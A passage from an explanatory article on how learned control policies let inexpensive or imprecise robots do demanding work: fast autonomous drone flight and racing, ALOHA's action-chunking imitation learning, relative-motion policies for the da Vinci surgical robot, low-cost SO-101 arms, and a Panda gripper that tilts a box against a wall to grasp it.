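The policy could run on such a small computer partly because it used very little information. It shrank each depth image to 16 by 12 pixels and kept a memory of earlier images. When Zhang and colleagues tried a larger network with images of 128 by 96 pixels, it did better in training but worse in testing. They suspected that the larger network had learned fine details that noisy depth images don't reproduce.

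In a real forest the drone reached 20 m/s, twice the speed of the best earlier system, which used imitation learning. The earlier flights used a different drone in different surroundings, so the new policy may not be the only reason for the increase. Success rates in simulation are a fairer comparison of the software, because Zhang and colleagues ran the methods in the same simulators. Their policy succeeded in 90% of runs and the best earlier method in 60%. The older policy did well in the simulated forest where it had trained but failed most of the time in a simulated city.

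Another experiment tested whether the drone needed to know its speed and position. Zhang and colleagues flew three versions of the policy towards a group of obstacles at 4, 7 and 10 m/s, ten times at each speed. One version received its velocity from an external tracking system, one from the usual onboard software that estimates motion from camera images, and one received no velocity. The versions with external tracking and with no velocity input reached the target every time. The version with onboard estimates crashed more often, especially at high speed. Evidently, bad velocity estimates were worse than none, and the network could infer the information it needed from the depth images and its own recent commands.

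These results show that fast flight among trees does not require a graphics processor or external tracking, but they do not show that a drone can do it without a sensor that measures distance. The $21 covered only the computer. The drone also carried a RealSense depth camera, which supplied finished depth images, so the computer did not have to calculate distances. Some of the other tests still used external tracking. In one, six drones swapped sides through a narrow gate without communicating, and some waited or backed away to let others through, but a tracking system supplied their velocities.

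Drag and limited thrust would have kept the drone from flying much faster. At around 9 m/s, drag slowed it by more than 5 m/s². If drag grows with the square of speed, the drone's maximum thrust of 13.7 N could sustain level flight at no more than about 24 m/s under any control policy. This estimate is rough because the drag was measured on a drone with propeller guards, but it suggests that the forest flight was already using most of the available thrust.

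Flying through tighter spaces remains harder. In *Learning Visuomotor Quadrotor Flight Through Dynamic Narrow Gaps via Differentiable Simulation*, Bianco, Ren and colleagues (2026) also trained a policy by differentiating through simulated physics, to fly a drone 38 cm wide and 10 cm high through a swinging gap of 80 by 25 cm. The policy succeeded in 99.3% of runs in the simulator where it was trained, 81% of runs in a more realistic simulator, and 8 of 10 real flights. In both failed real flights, the drone hit the bottom edge of the gap.

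The gap had bright LED edges, which made it easy to find in the camera image. A similar policy trained only on stationary gaps got through moving ones 6.6% of the time. Zhang and colleagues' drone had also trained only on stationary obstacles, but it could avoid moving ones. One likely reason is that a drone dodging a swinging object usually has room to spare, while a drone in a narrow gap has a few centimetres of clearance and loses sight of the edges just before it passes through.

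### From walking pace to beating champions

A racing drone has an easier visual task than one in a forest, because it is looking for gates of a known shape. Even so, the first autonomous racers were slower than a person walking. Bahnam and colleagues give these top speeds:

| Year | Event | Top speed |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Research competition, Daejeon | 0.6 m/s |
| 2017 | Research competition, Vancouver | 0.7 m/s |
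| 2018 | Research competition, Madrid | 2.0 m/s |
| 2019 | Research competition, Macau | 2.5 m/s |
| 2019 | AlphaPilot series | 9.2 m/s |
| 2022 | Swift against human champions | about 22 m/s |
| 2025 | Abu Dhabi | 28.2 m/s |

The top speed rose more than 40-fold in nine years, but the tracks and drones differed, so the rise can't be credited to software alone. Human pilots were flying much faster throughout that period, so the early speeds should not have been treated as a limit of the hardware.

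Swift, from the University of Zurich, was the first autonomous drone to beat champion pilots head to head. In 2022 it won multiple heats and set the fastest time on the course. The results became public in 2023. It carried a stereo camera, which estimates distance by comparing two views, and inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation. One network found the gates in the images. Another, trained by reinforcement learning, set the total thrust and rotation rates, the same commands a human pilot gives.

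Swift's engineers used an external tracking system, mainly to prepare the drone. They flew it in a hall where the system recorded its true position, and trained a model to correct the errors in the drone's onboard estimates. The race was also indoors, in a 30 by 30 m space they controlled. Swift therefore did not show whether a team could prepare a champion-level drone without a tracking system, in a hall that somebody else had set up.

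### Abu Dhabi, April 2025

The Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League and the Drone Champions League designed a competition around this question. They supplied the drone, which had one ordinary camera and inertial sensors, and banned external tracking at every stage, including preparation. Teams could not modify the track or measure it precisely. Another entrant's paper, *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025), describes the limited sensors as a deliberate test, which is harder where the surroundings have few visual features to navigate by.

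MonoRace, from Delft University of Technology, won. A network marks the pixels that belong to a gate, and another program finds the gate's corners. Every gate is a square with a 1.5 m opening, and its location is roughly known, so the software can calculate the drone's position from where the corners appear in the image. It combines this estimate with the inertial readings. A second network, with only three layers of 64 neurons, then sets the speed of each motor 500 times a second. Bahnam and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning in simulation, with heavy domain randomisation.

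The team also used the gates, rather than a tracking system, to calibrate the camera. The camera sat on a flexible mount, so its angle shifted after every crash or repair, and a small error in that angle spoils the position estimate. After each repair, the team flew a lap with a cautious policy. A program then adjusted the assumed camera angle until the predicted gate positions lined up with the gates in the recorded images. In simulation, this reduced errors of up to two degrees to less than one degree.

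Another hardware limit in MonoRace was the accelerometer, which could measure only up to 16 g. On sharp turns, thrust and frame vibration together exceeded this limit, and the false readings made the drone lose track of its position. Two of the first four flights with the fast policy crashed for this reason. The team kept the sensor and changed the software to use the acceleration predicted by a model of the drone whenever the readings became implausible. The next three flights all succeeded. Seven flights are too few for a reliable success rate, but they show that software could compensate for the sensor's limited range.

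A badly placed camera cable corrupted between 8% and 75% of the images in ten recorded flights. The drone completed the course with half its images damaged. In the worst case, it flew more than 25 m with no valid image and passed through one gate before hitting the next.

In the knockout races, MonoRace beat three former world champions. It finished the quarter-final in 17.18 seconds and the semi-final in 16.59, and neither opponent finished. The official results list no finishing time for either side in the final. Two of the three humans finished other heats, but their best time was 19.71 seconds, so the drone was faster and also had better luck avoiding crashes. DeGeurin calls MonoRace the first AI-controlled drone to beat a human pilot in an international racing competition.

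MonoRace ran its small control network on a simple microcontroller, but finding the gates 90 times a second took a more expensive computer, an NVIDIA Orin NX board with a graphics processor. Zhang and colleagues' drone used a $21 computer but needed a depth camera. The two results refute separate claims about which components are necessary, but neither shows that a drone could fly this fast with one ordinary camera and a $21 computer.

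The Abu Dhabi races also allow a comparison of policies on the same hardware, which the half-marathon did not. The AI teams flew the drone that the organisers supplied, and in an event with four drones flying together, MonoRace was more than twice as fast as the slowest. The difference must have come mainly from the policies, although slower teams may have been flying cautiously on purpose. MonoRace finished only third in that event. It could not detect other drones and flew into one while lapping it.

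### The races of 2026

The second Abu Dhabi championship took place on 21 and 22 January 2026, again with one camera and inertial sensors. TII Racing, from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, set the fastest autonomous lap at 12.032 seconds, and the Delft team was second at 12.832. The racing league, A2RL, attributed the teams' gains in speed and steadiness since 2025 almost entirely to better software. The league has an interest in this account and reports no test of the old software on the new course to confirm it.

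This time a human pilot, MinChan Kim of South Korea, beat TII Racing's drone by five heats to four. Dajani (2026), in *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi*, reports that Kim often let the drone lead in the early heats and flew clean, controlled lines while waiting for it to crash. In the deciding heat, the drone hit a gate and could not continue.

Aaesha Al Shehhi, a senior researcher on the losing team, told Dajani that Kim recovered after a fall and the autonomous drone did not. Since a drone under human control could recover, this looks like a software problem, at least after mild collisions. Al Shehhi also said unfamiliar lighting can interfere with the camera, and air from a nearby drone can disturb the sensors until the drone loses control. In a race between four autonomous drones, two hit gates almost immediately, one spiralled off the course and one finished.

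Training on more varied light and turbulence might solve much of this. Near darkness is different, because an image with too little information limits every policy that depends on it. Bahnam and colleagues' drone would also have trouble with a round gate, because its software looks for four corners. Human pilots adapt to new gate shapes without training, so a single camera must supply enough information to do that.

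The AI Grand Prix, founded by the defence company Anduril, was a stricter test of software on identical drones. According to AI Grand Prix, every team races the same model, built by Neros Technologies, and the *Official Rules* forbid hardware changes. About 3,000 teams entered the virtual qualifying rounds, according to Georgia Tech's *Woodruff School Team Ranks Among Top 10 of AI Drone Competition*, and the best went to California in September 2026 to fly real drones.

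Brejlová's *Z tisíců týmů až mezi deset nejlepších* describes that round from the viewpoint of a Czech team, Remānguys. Each drone had one camera and no satellite positioning, and nobody knew exactly where the gates would be. A team from Kazakhstan flew at full speed into the frame of the first gate and destroyed its drone. The Czechs chose a more cautious approach, in which their drone found one gate, flew through it and only then looked for the next. One team member compared this to a robot vacuum cleaner moving around a flat. They still broke two of their four drones, but they came ninth of fifteen and qualified for the final.

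Much of the speed in earlier races evidently depended on knowing the course. At Abu Dhabi, MonoRace had a map of the gates and had trained in simulation for that track. In California the drones had to find the gates as they flew, and a slow, careful policy could beat several others on the same hardware. The Drone Champions League scheduled the final for November 2026 in Columbus, Ohio, where the rules allowed teams to practise on the course before race day.

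## Precise work with imprecise robot arms

Manufacturers usually describe a robot arm's precision with two figures. *Accuracy* is how close the gripper comes to a point when the arm receives that point's coordinates. *Repeatability* is how closely the gripper returns to the same place when the arm repeats a command. An arm can be repeatable but inaccurate, like a clock that is always ten minutes fast.

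A robot that slots a battery into a remote control will fail if its gripper is a few millimetres out, so the job seems to need an accurate arm. Zhao, Kumar and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* that such work typically requires "high-end robots, accurate sensors, or careful calibration". They stated this claim about components, softened by "typically", to challenge it.

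### ALOHA and its operators

The ALOHA robot, the stationary predecessor of Mobile ALOHA, has two ViperX arms that cost about $5,600 each. Each arm has an accuracy of 5–8 mm, a repeatability of 1 mm and a working payload of 750 g, and ends in a simple two-finger gripper. Four ordinary webcams supply the images, one on each wrist, one in front and one above. The whole system cost less than $20,000, about as much as a single higher-end research arm.

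An operator drives the robot with two smaller "leader" arms whose joints are arranged like those of the robot's own arms. When the operator moves a leader by hand, each joint of the larger arm copies the angle of the matching joint on the leader. The software therefore doesn't have to calculate joint angles from a desired gripper position, which often fails when a six-jointed arm is in an awkward pose. The weight of the leaders also steadies the operator's hands.

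The computer records the leaders' joint angles as the commands to imitate. When a gripper presses on something, the larger arm can't quite reach its leader's angles, and the size of the gap determines how hard its motors push. The recorded commands therefore contain some information about force, even though the policy receives no force readings.

ALOHA did well on the teleoperation test even without learning. Zhao and colleagues found videos of 15 tasks performed with a pair of remote-controlled robot hands that cost at least $400,000. ALOHA's operators reproduced 14 of the tasks in about the same time, including playing Jenga, using a pipette and plugging in a USB cable. They couldn't reproduce the other, rolling two balls around in a palm, because ALOHA has no palms. The arms were evidently precise enough for a lot of fine work when a person corrected their movements.

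Those corrections had to be frequent. Six students threaded a zip tie in 20 seconds on average when the robot read their movements 50 times a second, but needed 33 seconds when it read them 5 times a second.

### Predicting movements in chunks

ALOHA was trained on its tasks by imitation learning. The simplest form of imitation learning predicts one command at a time from the camera images and joint angles, and it suffers from *compounding error*. A small mistake moves the gripper to a position slightly different from any in the demonstrations. The model then sees images less like those it was trained on, so its next prediction is worse and the gripper drifts further. ALOHA's tasks took 8 to 14 seconds, or 400 to 700 commands, and a mistake in any command could start a drift.

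Zhao and colleagues' method, *action chunking with transformers* (ACT), predicts the next 100 commands, or two seconds of movement, at once. A task of 500 commands then needs five predictions instead of 500. Suppose each prediction had a 1% chance of starting a drift that the robot could not recover from. The robot would avoid such a drift 0.7% of the time with 500 predictions and 95% of the time with five. The real gain is smaller, because 100 commands are harder to predict than one.

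Chunks also help with pauses. If a demonstrator stopped for a moment, a policy that uses only the current image has no record of how long the robot has been still, and it may keep the robot there forever. A chunk can include both the pause and the movement that ends it.

A robot that carried out each chunk in full would ignore its cameras for two seconds at a time and jerk at every join. ACT therefore makes a new 100-command prediction at every step. Up to 100 overlapping chunks then contain a command for the present moment, and the robot uses their weighted average:

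a = Σ wᵢaᵢ / Σ wᵢ, where wᵢ = e^(−mi)

Here a₀ is the oldest prediction for this moment, a₁ is the next oldest, and so on. A smaller m gives recent predictions more weight, so new images affect the movement sooner. This method averages only predictions for the same moment, whereas ordinary smoothing distorts the motion by blending commands meant for different moments.

Zhao and colleagues tested each part of the method on two simulated tasks. Without averaging, success rose from 1% for single commands to 44% for chunks of 100. Chunks of 200 or 400 did slightly worse, probably because the robot was moving almost without feedback. Averaging added about 3 percentage points.

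People never do a task the same way twice, so during training the network also receives an input that summarises how each demonstration went. This input is set to zero when the robot works alone. When it was left out of training, success with human demonstrations fell from 35.3% to 2%.

### Six tasks on the real robot

The team recorded 50 demonstrations of each task, except for the cable tie, which had 100. That came to between 10 and 20 minutes of movement per task. They then ran each policy 25 times:

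| Task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Put a battery into a remote control | 96% |
| Put a shoe on a model foot and fasten it | 92% |
| Open a ziploc bag | 88% |
| Open the lid of a small condiment cup | 84% |
| Cut a piece of tape and hang it on a box | 64% |
| Thread a velcro cable tie through its own loop | 20% |

Four earlier imitation-learning methods never completed the bag or battery task. The team tested the best of them on the other tasks, and it failed every time. Since the robot and the demonstrations were the same, the whole difference in results came from the policy.

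The robot had to thread a cable tie 2 mm thick through the tie's own 3 mm loop. It picked up the tie in 92% of trials, caught its tail in 40% and threaded it in 20%. Zhao and colleagues attribute the failures to the difficulty of seeing a small black tie against a dark background. An operator had used the arms to thread the tie 100 times for the demonstrations, so the hardware was capable of the task.

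Another policy failed in all ten attempts to unwrap a sweet, though an operator had unwrapped 50 sweets with the same grippers. In a more lenient test that allowed ten tries per sweet, it unwrapped three out of five. The seam could end up anywhere on the wrapper, and even the operators found it hard to see.

ALOHA's hardware made other tasks difficult. Its motors were too weak to twist open a sealed bottle of water, opening child-proof pill bottles required more fingers, and opening drinks cans required something like a fingernail. The arms' poor accuracy, the most obvious weakness in their specification, did not cause these failures.

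The results apply to fairly tidy surroundings. Each policy knew one task, and the objects started at varying points along a 15 cm line.

### How repeated correction makes up for poor accuracy

ALOHA could do precise work partly because it performed the tasks with the same arms that had recorded the demonstrations. If a joint reads two degrees too high, it does so in both the demonstration and the performance, so the errors cancel. This cancellation depends more on the arms' 1 mm repeatability than on their 5–8 mm accuracy.

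The rest comes from closed-loop control, in which the robot keeps looking at the result of its movements and correcting them. Suppose a gripper starts 6 mm from its target. Each time the robot looks, it removes 60% of the remaining error, but up to 0.5 mm of new error creeps in. (These numbers are illustrative and do not come from measurements of ALOHA.) If eₙ is the largest possible error after n looks, then

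eₙ₊₁ = 0.4eₙ + 0.5

The bound falls from 6 mm to 2.9, 1.7 and 1.2 mm, and settles at about 0.8 mm. In general, if each look removes a fraction r of the error and adds at most d, the bound approaches d/r. This limit doesn't depend on the starting error, so an arm that started 20 mm out would end up just as close after a few more looks.

The arm doesn't have to move by the right amount either. An arm that covered only 60% of every commanded distance would behave exactly as in the example.

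The remaining error is the fresh error, d, which comes partly from loose joints and vibration and partly from judging the gap in a camera image. If an image 640 pixels wide covers 20 cm, each pixel covers about 0.3 mm. A camera mounted close to the work covers less per pixel, so it can help more than a better arm. Poor contrast makes the gap harder to judge, which fits ALOHA's trouble with the black cable tie.

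If the camera misjudges a hole's position by 1 mm in the same way every time, looking again does not help, because the robot will steadily correct toward the wrong place. *InsertAnything* (2026) describes a policy that also receives force readings while putting pegs into tight holes. When its estimate of the hole's position was off, contact forces helped it find the right direction, and it succeeded more often while pressing less hard. So the component claim may still hold for some very tight fits, but the necessary component would be force sensing rather than an accurate arm.

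### A surgical robot with unreliable joint readings

The da Vinci surgical robot costs far more than ALOHA but has a similar weakness. A surgeon at a console controls instruments inside the patient while watching them through an endoscope, a camera on a thin tube. *Surgical Robot Transformer (SRT)* (Kim, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reports that by 2021, surgeons had performed over 10 million operations with about 6,500 of these robots.

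The robot's estimate of where its instruments are can be wrong by up to 5 cm. The largest errors come from the set-up joints, which people move by hand to position the arms before use. Only potentiometers, simple sensors that turn an angle into a voltage, measure these joints. Slack and bending in the mechanism add to the error. A surgeon can compensate by watching the instrument tips, which a program that relies on the joint readings can't do.

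Kim and colleagues wrote that these flaws made the robot fail at even simple camera-guided tasks. *Overcoming Imperfect Kinematics in Surgical Robotics Through Sim-to-Real Visuomotor Learning* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) likewise says that unreliable internal sensors have largely held back the automation of surgery. Neither team concluded that the robot needed better sensors.

Kim and colleagues instead changed how the policy expresses a movement. Let p be the instrument's true position and p* the place it should go. Suppose the joints report every position with an offset, which was b₁ during the demonstrations and is b₂ today because someone has moved the set-up joints. A policy that learned absolute coordinates sends the instrument to the point that had the reading p* + b₁. Today, that reading belongs to a different place:

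p* + b₁ − b₂

If the two offsets differ by 2 cm, the instrument misses by 2 cm. A policy that learned relative movements has learned the difference between two readings, from which the offset drops out:

(p* + b₁) − (p + b₁) = p* − p

The robot adds this difference to its current reading, p + b₂, and arrives at p*. The offset cancels exactly only if it stays the same throughout the movement, so this works best for short movements.

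To test this, the team recorded a figure-of-eight movement and replayed it after shifting the robot to one side and then the other. They also used ACT to train policies on rubber pads, with 250 demonstrations of passing a needle between grippers and 500 of tying a knot. The policies received only camera images as input.

| How the policy expresses movement | Replay error: original position, then two shifted ones | Needle handover | Knot |
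|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute position | 0.6, 1.9, 2.8 mm | 0 of 9 | 0 of 20 |
| Relative, along the gripper's axes | 0.9, 0.9, 0.7 mm | 5 of 9 | 18 of 20 |
| Relative, along the camera's axes | 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 mm | 9 of 9 | 18 of 20 |

Absolute commands were the most precise until the robot moved. With them, the instruments almost never reached the needle or thread and often hit the pad. Among the relative methods, using the gripper's own axes caused trouble when the gripper had to turn about 90 degrees to hand over the needle, because the policy had to infer the gripper's orientation from the images before it could choose a direction. Using the camera's axes avoids this problem because they stay fixed.

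Relative commands are not always better. Zhao and colleagues found that ALOHA did worse when the policy predicted changes in joint angles instead of the angles themselves. This is probably because ALOHA's arms stay bolted in place, so absolute commands mean the same thing every day.

The da Vinci result also depended on extra cameras, which Kim and colleagues had attached to the instruments' wrists. Without them, the robot tied only 4 knots out of 20. Surgeons normally work without wrist cameras, so the endoscope alone may well give enough information for a better policy.

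### Correcting the joints by camera

Yan and colleagues kept the joint readings as an input and trained a policy to correct for their errors. They first used reinforcement learning in simulation to train a "teacher" that follows a given path using the true joint angles. They then trained a "student" to imitate the teacher using joint readings with random offsets of up to 0.05 radians and the image positions of five points on the instrument. An error of 0.05 radians at one joint shifts a tip 10 cm from that joint by 5 mm. They also trained the student on situations that its own mistakes led to, using the teacher's corrections as targets. In simulation, the student stayed within about 1.2 mm of the path, compared with 0.6 mm for the teacher.

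A test on the real robot compared the student with a plain replay of a person's recorded movements. The task involved placing a peg on a vertical stick. At the original location, replay succeeded in 20 of 20 trials and the student in 18. Both did well after a shift of 2 cm. When the whole task moved 4 cm to either side, replay failed every time and the student succeeded in 15 of 20 trials. At 6 cm, the student succeeded in 11.

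Replay did so well at first because the robot's errors are repeatable. The recorded motion already compensated for the errors in that part of the workspace, but the errors changed when the arm was in a different pose. Testing only at the original location would have made the robot seem accurate and the learned policy unnecessary.

The student depended heavily on the camera. It failed all ten trials without the five points and succeeded in only three when two of them were hidden. A person also had to mark the points at the start and supply the path to follow, so the policy handled only the precise movement.

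### Pig gallbladders and live rabbits

Recovering from mistakes matters more in longer procedures. If a robot completes each step 99% of the time, it will get through 17 independent steps only 84% of the time. *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) addressed this with two networks. One uses recent images to produce an instruction in words, which may be the next step or a correction such as moving a gripper to the left. The other turns the instruction into movement. Demonstrators deliberately put the robot in bad situations, such as a missed grasp, and recorded how to recover. The project page reports about 18,000 demonstrations in total, on more than 30 pig gallbladders (*SRT-H*, 2025).

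The robot then successfully clipped and cut the ducts and arteries of all eight new gallbladders it was tested on. According to ZME Science, it corrected itself about six times per procedure. The result is encouraging, but the robot's true success rate is still very uncertain, since a robot that succeeds 69% of the time would get all eight right about one time in twenty.

The robot performed only part of a gallbladder removal, on organs outside the body that did not bleed or move with breathing. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* reports that people loaded the clips and changed the tools, and that the robot was nearly 41% slower than an expert surgeon in a preliminary comparison.

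Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, moved on to live animals. Their robot removed the appendix in three of four rabbits, while a surgeon told it which phase of the operation it was in. They used different arms, and the imprecise hardware was a small sensor that recorded how a surgeon moved ordinary hand-held instruments. The sensor's compass heading drifted in the operating room, but by at most 0.06 degrees over the 1.6 seconds of one chunk, so the team used relative movements, as Kim and colleagues had.

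The team could not ignore every error in the sensor. In an early version, its depth readings arrived about a third of a second late, which produced errors of 2.7 mm during movement. After they corrected the timing, the error halved, and the policy's success at lifting the appendix in simulation rose from 19% to 81%. Errors like these enter the training data, so the policy learns to aim for the wrong place.

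### Arms for a few hundred dollars

By 2026, ALOHA's arms no longer looked especially cheap. The SO-101, an open-source arm with 3D-printed parts, costs from $100 in its simplest form to $500 ready-assembled, according to heise online's *Hugging Face reveals construction plans for 100-dollar AI robot arm*. In Singh, Samuel and colleagues' *Bimanual Manipulation Within an 8 GB Budget* (2026), a pair of SO-101s running ACT picked up a beanbag and put it in a marked area in 19 of 20 trials after 100 demonstrations. The policy ran on the entry-level model in NVIDIA's line of small computers for robots.

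That computer needed 114 milliseconds for each prediction, but the robot needed a new command every 100 milliseconds, so the computer was too slow for a policy that predicts one command at a time. With chunks of 100 commands, it had to predict only once every ten seconds. Converting the network to lower-precision arithmetic and optimising it for the computer cut the time to 18 milliseconds, fast enough to predict at every step.

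The beanbag result is weaker evidence of precision. In those trials the robot carried out whole chunks of actions, so it moved for ten seconds at a time without using new images. This works for a soft bag that the grippers can hold in many ways. Singh and colleagues warn that a rigid part with a tight fit would leave much less room for error.

Cheap arms have also become more precise. The arm in *EveryDayVLA* (2025) costs about $300 and has a repeatability of 10 mm, ten times worse than ALOHA's. *Strong, Accurate, and Low-Cost Robot Manipulator* (Chebly, Little and colleagues, 2025) describes an arm with a repeatability below 1 mm and materials costing less than $215. Low cost is therefore no longer a reliable sign of low precision. This arm's precision comes from cable drives, belts and a stiff printed structure, not from learning.

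Self-assembly can also leave two SO-101 arms with motors mounted at slightly different angles, so the same command puts them in different poses. *VLA-REPLICA* (2026) sets every arm to a standard L shape and measures its angles from there, which lets different arms share a policy. This is ordinary calibration, but it needs no expensive equipment.

### Payload, speed, reliability and wear

Cheap arms still carry very little. The *EveryDayVLA* arm can carry 0.2 kg and Chebly and colleagues' arm 0.63 kg, both less than ALOHA's 0.75 kg. To strengthen the grip in *ALOHA 2*, Aldaco, Armstrong and colleagues (2024) redesigned the grippers and raised the closing force from 12.8 to 27.9 newtons.

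Gears can give a small motor more torque, but they make the arm stiff. Hugging Face's *SO-101* instructions specify motors with 1:345 gearing. *TinyARM-X* (2026) explains that a motor's inertia, as felt at the joint, grows with the square of the gear ratio, so this gearing multiplies it by about 119,000. The joint therefore hardly yields when pushed, a drawback in tasks that need gentle contact.

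As with drones, the faster a robot arm moves, the harder it is to correct its errors. At 0.7 m/s, the top speed of the *EveryDayVLA* arm, a gripper moves 7 cm between images from a camera that takes ten per second. Yee and colleagues' robot worked more slowly than the surgeon it had learned from. The surgeon moved the instruments at up to 110 mm/s, but the controller limited the robot to 50 mm/s.

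A success rate that is impressive in a laboratory can be too low for a factory. ALOHA's best result was 96%, and at that rate a machine that fitted 1,000 batteries a day would fail about 40 times. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) reports that plain imitation learning was too unreliable at inserting cables for a real production line. The engineers cropped the images and gave the policy the coordinates of the holes. They also added a load cell, a force sensor that detects a stuck cable, so that the robot could pull back and try again.

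Cheap parts also wear out. Aldaco and colleagues replaced ALOHA's gripping tape, which wore down with use, and the rubber bands that supported its leader arms, partly to reduce the time a large fleet spent under repair. Wear matters more for robots that learn by practising, since they may repeat a movement thousands of times. In *Practice Is Not Free* (2026), an SO-101 arm practises two tasks unattended while a program records what each attempt uses up. The program does not yet use those records to choose what the arm practises next, but the researchers propose a version that would.

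## A two-finger gripper that uses the wall

The Franka Panda, a robot arm common in research laboratories, has a gripper with two parallel fingers that open to about 8 cm. This gripper seems unable to pick up a 15 by 20 by 5 cm cardboard box lying flat on a table. The box is too wide to grip from above. It is thin enough to grip from the side, with one finger on top and one underneath, but the table blocks the lower finger.

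The argument is valid for a box that does not move. To hold a rigid box, parallel fingers have to press on opposite faces less than 8 cm apart, and the only such pair is the top and the bottom. Pinching a corner would need very sticky fingertips. The bottom face rests on the table, so there is no room for a finger, whatever policy controls it. But the robot can tilt the box to make room. For a finger 2 cm thick, the near edge has to rise at least 2 cm, a tilt of only about 8 degrees.

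This hardware limit was mostly implicit in how engineers wrote grasping software. As Zhou and Held (2022) note in *Learning to Grasp the Ungraspable with Emergent Extrinsic Dexterity*, programs that carried out a planned grasp usually looked for a collision-free path that left the object more or less still. If there was no such path, the robot didn't attempt the grasp.

### Surfaces, gravity and motion in place of fingers

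An older claim about the components a robot needs concerned moving an object within the hand, as a person does when adjusting their grip on a hammer. In the early 1980s Kenneth Salisbury, who later led the PR1 project, analysed how a hand with three fingers and three motors per finger could do this using only its fingertips. According to the Carnegie Mellon University Robotics Institute's *Extrinsic Dexterity* page, a hand that relies entirely on its fingers needs at least three of them and nine motors.

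In *Extrinsic Dexterity*, Chavan Dafle, Rodriguez and colleagues (2014) described another way for a robot to change its grip on an object. It can use things outside the hand, such as gravity, nearby surfaces and the motion of the arm, and they called this *extrinsic dexterity*. People do it when they tap two chopsticks on a table to even them up. The researchers' robot hand had three fingers but only one motor, so by itself it could only open and close. They programmed 12 ways for it to change its grip, including pushing a block against a fence to turn it and tossing an object up to catch it differently.

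The researchers ran each of the 12 movements 50 times. Ten worked every time, and the other two worked 34 and 41 times. A long sequence of these movements succeeded in only 15 of 30 attempts, and most of the failures happened because one toss left the object too far off-centre for the next step. The robot did not measure or correct anything along the way, and they had tuned every movement by hand for particular objects.

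So a hand doesn't need nine motors to reposition an object, but the arm has to do some of the work instead. To throw an object, the arm has to accelerate faster than gravity. Chavan Dafle and colleagues used an industrial arm that could reach about twice the acceleration of gravity, and they pointed out that the arms researchers typically use in everyday human settings could not perform many of the movements.

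### A reward that never mentions the wall

Zhou and Held used reinforcement learning instead of programming the movements. In simulation, they put a box in a bin, next to a wall, and gave a Panda a target position for its gripper at the side of the box, with one finger above the box and one below. At the start, part of this target is inside the table.

The policy receives the target and the current positions of the gripper and the box. Twice a second it outputs a small movement of the gripper, up to 3 cm and 0.2 radians. With the signs written out, its reward is

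r = −(α₁ΔT + α₂Δθ) − β Σ hᵢ

Here ΔT is the distance between the gripper and the target, and Δθ is the difference between their angles. The last term is a penalty based on six points on an imaginary gripper at the target, where hᵢ is how far point i lies below the table top, or zero if it is above. The target moves with the box, so the robot can reduce this penalty only by tilting or lifting the box. Without the penalty, the policy more often got stuck with the gripper close to the target and the box still flat.

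The reward has no term for the wall. With the full reward, the simulated robot reached a single fixed target in 100% of trials after fewer than 4,000 attempts of 20 seconds each, or about 22 hours of robot time. In the typical solution, the gripper puts its upper finger against the side of the box and pushes the box into the wall, which tilts the box. Once the lower finger is underneath, the gripper lets the box drop onto that finger, lines itself up and is ready to close. Sometimes the policy stands the box on its side instead and then grips it.

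The robot uses its upper finger, though a person might expect it to scoop the box up with the lower one. The fingers of a parallel gripper can't bend to roll underneath the box, and policies that tried scooping during training usually got stuck.

Zhou and Held also chose soft settings for the software that turned the policy's outputs into motor torques, so that the gripper yielded when it pressed on something. With stiffer settings, the simulated robot succeeded less often, and the real one deformed the box and the bin.

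The robot discovered on its own how to use the wall, but the researchers had made this easy. They chose the bin, started the box within 2 cm of the wall and gave the arm enough room to reach it.

### With and without the wall

Zhou and Held then removed the walls of the bin and trained again. Success fell from 100% to 0%, and the robot pushed the box off the table.

A simple calculation shows why the wall helps. Suppose a finger pushes low on the near side of a box of weight W with a horizontal force N. Friction allows it to lift with a force of up to μ_f N, where μ_f is the coefficient of friction between finger and box. To tilt the box about its far edge, the finger has to carry half the weight, so μ_f N must be at least W/2. The table carries the other half, and its friction can resist a push of at most μ_t W/2 before the box slides away. On an open table, the finger can therefore tilt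 the box only if

μ_f μ_t ≥ 1

The simulator's default friction values were 3 for the gripper and 0.3 for the table, which give a product of 0.9, so the box slides. A wall stops the sliding and lets the finger push as hard as necessary. In the same model, however, pushing above about half the box's height would give enough extra leverage to tilt it even without a wall. The 0% result therefore reflects what one training method found on an open table, not a physical bound.

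The result still shows how much a machine's abilities depend on its surroundings. The arm, gripper and learning method stayed the same, and only E, the surroundings in the capability formula, changed. The Panda gained an ability from having a wall nearby, whereas the PR2 lost one when the clothes dryer mentioned earlier was beside a wall. The gripper's specified opening of 8 cm is accurate, but it isn't enough to work out which boxes the gripper can pick up.

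### Ten test cases on a real robot

For the physical robot, Zhou and Held used a form of domain randomisation that starts with one simulated box and widens the range of sizes, weights and friction as the policy improves. They ran ten trials in each of ten test cases and counted a success when the robot lifted the object. The policy succeeded in 78% of trials, compared with 33% for one trained without randomisation. Some of the cases were:

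| Object | Weight | Without randomisation | With randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard box | 128 g | 9/10 | 9/10 |
| Same box with four erasers inside | 237 g | 6/10 | 10/10 |
| Same box with eight erasers inside | 345 g | 3/10 | 4/10 |
| Box covered in tape | 50 g | 0/10 | 7/10 |
| Bottle | 112 g | 0/10 | 8/10 |
| Plastic container | 61 g | 0/10 | 10/10 |
| Same container, turned round | 61 g | 0/10 | 6/10 |

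You could not have predicted this pattern from the robot's specifications. The arm can lift far more than 345 g, but the simulated boxes of that size weighed only up to about 260 g, and the loose erasers also shifted during the lift. The policy did quite well on the bottle and the container even though it had trained only on boxes. The most common failure was repeatedly tilting the object and dropping it.

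The robot also needed information it would not have in an ordinary kitchen. Zhou and Held measured or scanned every object beforehand, and during each trial a program located the object by matching its known shape to the view from a depth camera.

### Walls that are distant, too tall or missing

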